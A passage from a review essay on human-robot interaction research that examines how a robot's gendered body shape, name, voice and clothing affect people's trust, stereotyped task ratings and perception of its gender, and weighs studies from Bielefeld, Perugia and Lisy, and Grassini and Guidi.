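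The stereotyped words and the speaker's voice did not guide people's gaze as she had predicted. Of the experiments with robots, Experiment 3 came closest to her prediction. Participants tended to look at the robot whose gender matched the adverb, particularly when the speaker's gender matched it too. In Experiment 4, participants seemed to have trouble inferring the target's gender from the verb, as in Experiment 2.

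Participants sometimes looked at the character that contradicted the stereotype. In Experiment 1, those who heard a female voice looked at the character who matched the adverb, while those who heard a male voice looked at the other one. Bernotat concludes from all four experiments that listeners first tried to understand the sentence and then, once they knew that it referred to a male or female target, tried to counter the stereotype. If she is right, trying to avoid sexism affects even where people look, and participants in the body-shape surveys, who had much more time, could easily have adjusted their ratings too.

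However, she arrived at this interpretation after her main predictions had failed, so it needs a separate test. People may look at an unexpected character because they are surprised, or because they are checking that they have understood correctly. The predicted pattern may also have been absent because the words called up only weak stereotypes.

Guerra, Bernotat and colleagues (2021) found a clearer result in a related experiment. People listened to passive sentences about stereotypically male or female actions, and used the stereotypes to predict who was performing the action. The effect was larger for stereotypically female actions and was unrelated to the listeners' attitudes about gender. In the replication with the M1, such attitudes did affect people's ratings. Attitudes may matter more when people have time to think about an answer, but this is only a guess, because the two studies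 differ in many other ways.

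## Since 2021: how the findings have fared

The 35 papers Perugia and Lisy reviewed, including the two on body shape, cover 3,902 participants and 132 measured outcomes. The robot's gender had a main effect on 22 of these outcomes, meaning it affected participants' average answers. If gender made no difference, about seven of the 132 tests would still be significant by chance, so some of the 22 effects are probably real.

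Most of the main effects of robot gender that Perugia and Lisy counted concern stereotypes. People tended to rate female robots as more communal and better suited to female tasks. None of the ten measures of competence, fifteen of likability or eight of acceptance showed a main effect. The body-shape surveys fit this pattern except on trust. They found greater affective trust in a female robot, and Perugia and Lisy cite no other paper for that result. The review's count is crude, though, because a small experiment that misses a real effect counts the same as a large one that finds none.

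Perugia and Lisy's review weakens one alternative explanation of the 2017 results, that the mostly female participants trusted a robot of their own gender more. For sixteen outcomes, the effect of the robot's gender depended on the participant's. The results favoured a robot of the participant's own gender for eight of these outcomes and a robot of the other gender for the other eight. Perugia and Lisy consider the pattern clear only for children.

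Perugia and Lisy also point out that most of the positive results came from pictures. Only three of the 35 papers, the Flobi experiment and the two on the M1, used still images. All three came from Bielefeld and asked similar questions about traits and tasks. Perugia and Lisy rank body proportions and facial features as the most successful gender cues, but the pictures or the questions may partly explain that success.

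In 23 of the papers, people saw a physical robot. In one, by Rea and colleagues (2015), 39 people chatted with a NAO robot that the experimenters referred to as "he" or "she". Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues (2022), in *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots*, summarise the result as little or no transfer of gender stereotypes. A pronoun is a much weaker cue than an hourglass torso, but people who meet a robot can also judge it by what it does, and they seem to do so quickly. Perugia and Lisy describe an experiment by Paetzel and colleagues in which ratings of a robot's warmth and competence settled after two minutes of interaction and stayed the same over repeated meetings. An impression from the torso would have to last beyond those two minutes to matter in daily use.

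### Conflicting results on trust

Several experiments have tested whether people trust male and female robots differently, and their results seem to contradict the body-shape surveys. Law and colleagues (2020), whose work Perugia and Lisy include, told people a story about PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. In the story, a supervisor criticises a worker and leaves, and the robot, named Peter or Katie, reacts to the worker. *Why Should We Gender?* (2020), by Bryant and colleagues, used a video of Pepper with a male, female or neutral name and voice. *People's Perceptions of Gendered Robots Performing Gender Stereotypical Tasks* (2021), by Neuteboom and de Graaf, used a picture of Pepper with either a blue tie and the name Alexander or a pink scarf and the name Alexandra.

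| Robot | What differed | Participants | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, drawing | torso | 83 and 107 | more affective trust in the female-shaped robot; weaker evidence for more cognitive trust |
| PR2, story | name and voice | 198 and 421 | more trust in the male robot in one study, no significant difference in the other |
| Pepper, video | name and voice | 150 | no significant difference in trust in its competence |
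| Pepper, picture | clothing and name | 89 | no significant difference in trust in its capacity or its morality |

For cognitive trust, the conflict is small. The unadjusted difference in the first body-shape survey was about 0.2 standard deviations, which Bryant's team would probably have missed. If each participant saw one of the three versions, there were about 50 people per version, and the smallest difference the team had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was 0.56 standard deviations.

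The results on affective trust are harder to reconcile. Neuteboom and de Graaf measured moral trust, which is close to affective trust because it covers sincerity and ethics. Their male robot scored slightly higher than the female one (d = 0.31, p = 0.156). Given the sample size, the 95% confidence interval extends to a female advantage of only about 0.1, whereas the advantage in the 2017 survey was roughly 0.7.

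However, their participants may not have been comparing a male robot with a female one. In a pretest with 12 people, the robot with the scarf scored 7.67 and the one with the tie 5.56 on a scale from 1 (mostly male) to 9 (mostly female), so both were on the female side. Pepper's body is a likely reason, because *She's Electric* estimates that it is an even more extreme hourglass than the female-shaped M1. Bryant and colleagues also used Pepper. The torso was the same for every participant in both experiments, so they tested whether a name, a voice or clothing affects trust in a robot with an hourglass figure, not whether body shape does.

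Participants in these experiments also had more information about the robot. Neuteboom and de Graaf told people that the robot either analysed medical data to suggest treatments or gave patients emotional support. People trusted its capacity more when it did the analytical work (p = 0.031), regardless of its gender. In *Why Should We Gender?*, the robot's perceived competence at an occupation predicted trust better than its gender did. The earlier sorting experiment by Kuchenbrandt and colleagues was consistent with these results. People who see only a drawing don't know the robot's job, so they may rely more on shape.

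Law and colleagues found the opposite, with people trusting a robot named Katie less than one named Peter. This difference appeared when the experimenters varied the robot's emotional intelligence, but it was not significant when they varied only its capability and reliability (p = 0.103). Perhaps people expect more tact from a robot with a woman's name and judge it more harshly when it handles a colleague badly. A stereotype of warmth could then raise trust in a robot shown in a picture but lower it once the robot has acted. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and Law and colleagues did not check how male or female their robot seemed.

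### Newer tests of traits and tasks

Later studies have not consistently matched the Bielefeld team's finding that a robot's apparent gender affects only communion and female tasks. Perugia and Lisy describe a 2021 experiment by Perugia and others with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot's apparent gender affected ratings of agency but not of communion.

In *Models of (Often) Ambivalent Robot Stereotypes*, Perugia, Boor and colleagues (2023) had 120 people rate a much larger set of 80 robots on communion, agency and suitability for male and female tasks. Communion and agency formed separate dimensions, so a robot could be high on one and low on the other. Female robots with features such as eyelashes or clothing seemed more communal. Childlike robots with features such as cartoonish eyes also seemed more communal, but less agentic and less suited to tasks.

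If the female-shaped M1 had simply seemed childlike, it should also have seemed less agentic, which it did not. It may still have done well because it looked slight and harmless, since a slight adult figure might seem harmless without seeming childlike.

The most direct challenge to the findings about tasks comes from Grassini and Guidi (2026), who worked with Oronzo Parlangeli. They used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make pictures of two similar robots, one with masculine and one with feminine features. In a pretest, the masculine robot scored 6.7 out of 7 for masculinity and the feminine one 1.4. They then showed one picture to each of 329 people, 314 of whom remained in the study after attention checks. Some participants read that the robot was independent, decisive and self-confident, others that it was gentle, kind and aware of feelings, and a third group read nothing about its personality.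 The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

| Suited to | Masculine body | Feminine body | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine tasks | 4.78 | 4.29 | 0.001 |
| Feminine tasks | 4.06 | 4.06 | 0.812 |

The body affected suitability ratings for masculine tasks, such as repairing a bike or guarding a home, but not for feminine ones, such as caring for a child or preparing meals. This is the reverse of the Bielefeld result. Similarly, the gentle personality description lowered suitability for masculine tasks from 4.76 to 4.33 but did not significantly raise it for feminine tasks.

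The two sets of results are compatible for masculine tasks. The difference of 0.49 points is close to the 0.39 points in the 2017 survey. Body shape probably does affect how well a robot seems to suit these tasks, but the Bielefeld surveys had too few participants to confirm a gap of that size.

The results for feminine tasks conflict. The female-shaped M1 had an advantage of 1.2 points in 2017 and was ahead again in the replication, but the feminine robot in 2026 had no advantage. Grassini and Guidi suggest that their robots were not humanlike enough, and cite a survey by Parlangeli and colleagues. In it, 240 Italians each rated one masculine and one feminine robot for eight roles, from mowing the lawn to staying home with a sick child. Respondents judged masculine robots better suited to masculine roles however humanlike they were, but judged feminine robots better suited to feminine roles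 only when they were very humanlike.

That explanation does not fit the M1. The robot scores between 22 and 25 out of 100 for human-likeness in ABOT, a database of pictures of 251 humanlike robots, yet changing its torso made it seem better suited to childcare. The evidence for a threshold is also thin, because only one of the four feminine robots that Parlangeli and colleagues used was very humanlike. That robot, an android called Nadine, scored 96, while the others scored between 31 and 49. Nadine may have seemed suited to feminine roles for some other reason.

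A better explanation for the conflict may be that the male-shaped M1 looked more machinelike in the 2017 study. Grassini and Guidi chose two robots that pretest raters found about equally humanlike, and the feminine robot no longer had an advantage in caring tasks. Some of the Bielefeld effect may therefore have come from M1's mechanical look. Grassini and Guidi's study does not isolate that cause, because the two generated robots also differed in colour, posture and facial expression, and the tasks differed from those in Bielefeld.

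Grassini and Guidi found no effect of body (p = 0.787) or personality (p = 0.504) on trust. With 314 participants, trust in the different bodies is unlikely to differ by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. But their trust score averaged three questions about whether people would trust the robot, like to interact with it and accept its help. An increase in affective trust could fail to show up in that average, so the result is stronger evidence against a large general effect of body shape than against the specific effect the Bielefeld team reported.

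Body and personality interacted in one respect, which was how humanlike the robot seemed. People rated it more humanlike when the two matched (2.48 for the feminine pair and 2.41 for the masculine pair) than when they clashed (2.17 and 2.14). This suggests that people form expectations about a robot's personality from its gendered body, although meeting those expectations did not make them like or trust the robot more.

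### Are robots male by default?

Later surveys weakly support the idea that people see robots as male by default. In *The Shape of Our Bias* (2022), Giulia Perugia, Stefano Guidi and two co-authors asked 153 people to rate the robots in the ABOT database for femininity, masculinity and neutrality. Participants rated most of the robots as neutral or masculine. Legs and torsos made robots look masculine, while surface features such as eyelashes and clothing made them look feminine.

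In the Bielefeld drawings, a torso alone made a robot look female, whereas the database contains robots that engineers have built, few of which look feminine. In *How feminist do robots need to be?*, an Eindhoven University of Technology news article about the research, Perugia's guiding question is how far designers, a largely homogeneous group, build their own perceptions into robots. The male default may therefore come partly from how robots are designed, and not only from how people perceive them.

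Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023), in *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, tested whether language affects the gender people attribute to robots, since the German word for robot is grammatically masculine. They showed 15 robots without obvious gender markers to 41 German speakers and 41 people who spoke only English. On a scale from 0 (male) to 100 (female), the least humanlike robots averaged 48 and the most humanlike 34. Ten of the 15 differed significantly from the midpoint, all towards male. The two language groups' ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.081).

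A second study described four robots to 111 Germans using a feminine, masculine or neuter noun. The noun's grammatical gender did not affect how participants rated the robots' gender. When participants named the robots, 78% of the names were nicknames or described a function, which suggests that people often did not assign a gender. Another 17% of the names were male and 4% were female.

One of the four robots was the M1, which Roesler and colleagues selected because people saw it as gender-neutral. The unaltered robot looked roughly neutral, while the male-shaped drawing looked clearly more male than female, so the straight waist and broad shoulders probably did change how people saw it. This weakens the Bielefeld explanation that a male-shaped torso added nothing because people already saw the M1 as male.

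A male default also cannot explain why effects appeared only on the stereotypically female side. Bernotat and her co-authors used it to explain why the male shape made little difference. Parlangeli and colleagues, and later Grassini and Guidi, used it to explain why feminine features made little difference. They reasoned that if robots are basically male, a few feminine features are not enough to make one suitable for women's work. The same idea has been used to explain opposite results, and it would have to be stated more exactly before it could predict either. Parlangeli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had explicitly tested their version.

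### The dispute over gendered design

Some researchers argue that a robot's apparent gender should match its work because users prefer such a match. Parlangeli and colleagues cite an experiment by Tay and colleagues (2014), in which people preferred a male robot for security and a female one for healthcare. The 164 participants interacted with a physical robot, so the preference is not limited to pictures. Perugia and Lisy describe a study by Seo (2022) in which customers felt more pleasure and satisfaction with a female service robot than with a male one.

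But people can prefer some female robots even when matching robots to gender stereotypes brings no overall benefit. In another service study that Perugia and Lisy describe, Forgas-Coll and colleagues gave male and female robots cooperative or competitive personalities. People were more willing to use the cooperative female robot than the competitive male one, but the two robots that fitted the stereotypes did no better overall than the two that contradicted them.

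Perugia and Lisy reject people's preferences as a reason to gender robots, even where those preferences are real, because they may reflect an unequal society where people are used to seeing women serve. They consider gender more harmful than useful as a design feature, since it encourages stereotypes without making robots more likable or acceptable. They advise experimenters to test the unmodified robot first and to use as few gender cues as possible, keeping them subtle. ROBO-GAP, the public dataset from the ABOT survey, has ratings that can be used for this test.

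Avoiding gender is difficult in practice. Perugia and Lisy note that people assigned a gender even to a Furhat head with no face projected onto it. Results from Roesler and colleagues also suggest that people will tend to see a robot as male if designers leave out feminine features and make it more humanlike. A designer who wants a gender-neutral robot may have to adjust its proportions deliberately. The M1's ratings suggest that this is possible for a robot with shoulders and arms.

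Perugia and Lisy propose using gendered robots to make people question gender roles, rather than banning them, an option that Eyssel and Hegel had already raised in 2012. Eyssel's later work gives it some support. In a 2017 experiment with Natalia Reich-Stiebert, 120 people solved tasks from stereotypically male or female subjects with a NAO robot. Those who worked on male-typed tasks with a female robot were more willing to meet it again than those whose robot matched the task. However, Grassini and Guidi found that a robot whose personality contradicted its body seemed less humanlike, though they note that some designers may want that.

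The body-shape results suggest that people would accept a female-shaped robot in a stereotypically male role more readily than a male-shaped robot in a stereotypically female one. In 2017 people thought the female-shaped M1 almost as suitable for male tasks as the male-shaped one, but thought the male-shaped one poorly suited to female tasks. A female-shaped robot that carries goods would probably surprise few users, while users might at first be reluctant to accept a male-shaped one in a nursery.

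The importance of these findings depends partly on whether stereotyping a robot changes how people treat one another, which Perugia and Lisy list as an open question. Parlangeli and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Winkle and colleagues (2021), in which boys showed less bias about girls' ability to understand computer science after a robot had answered with arguments. The robot changed the boys' attitudes through what it said, and the shape of a robot's torso might have a weaker effect or none.
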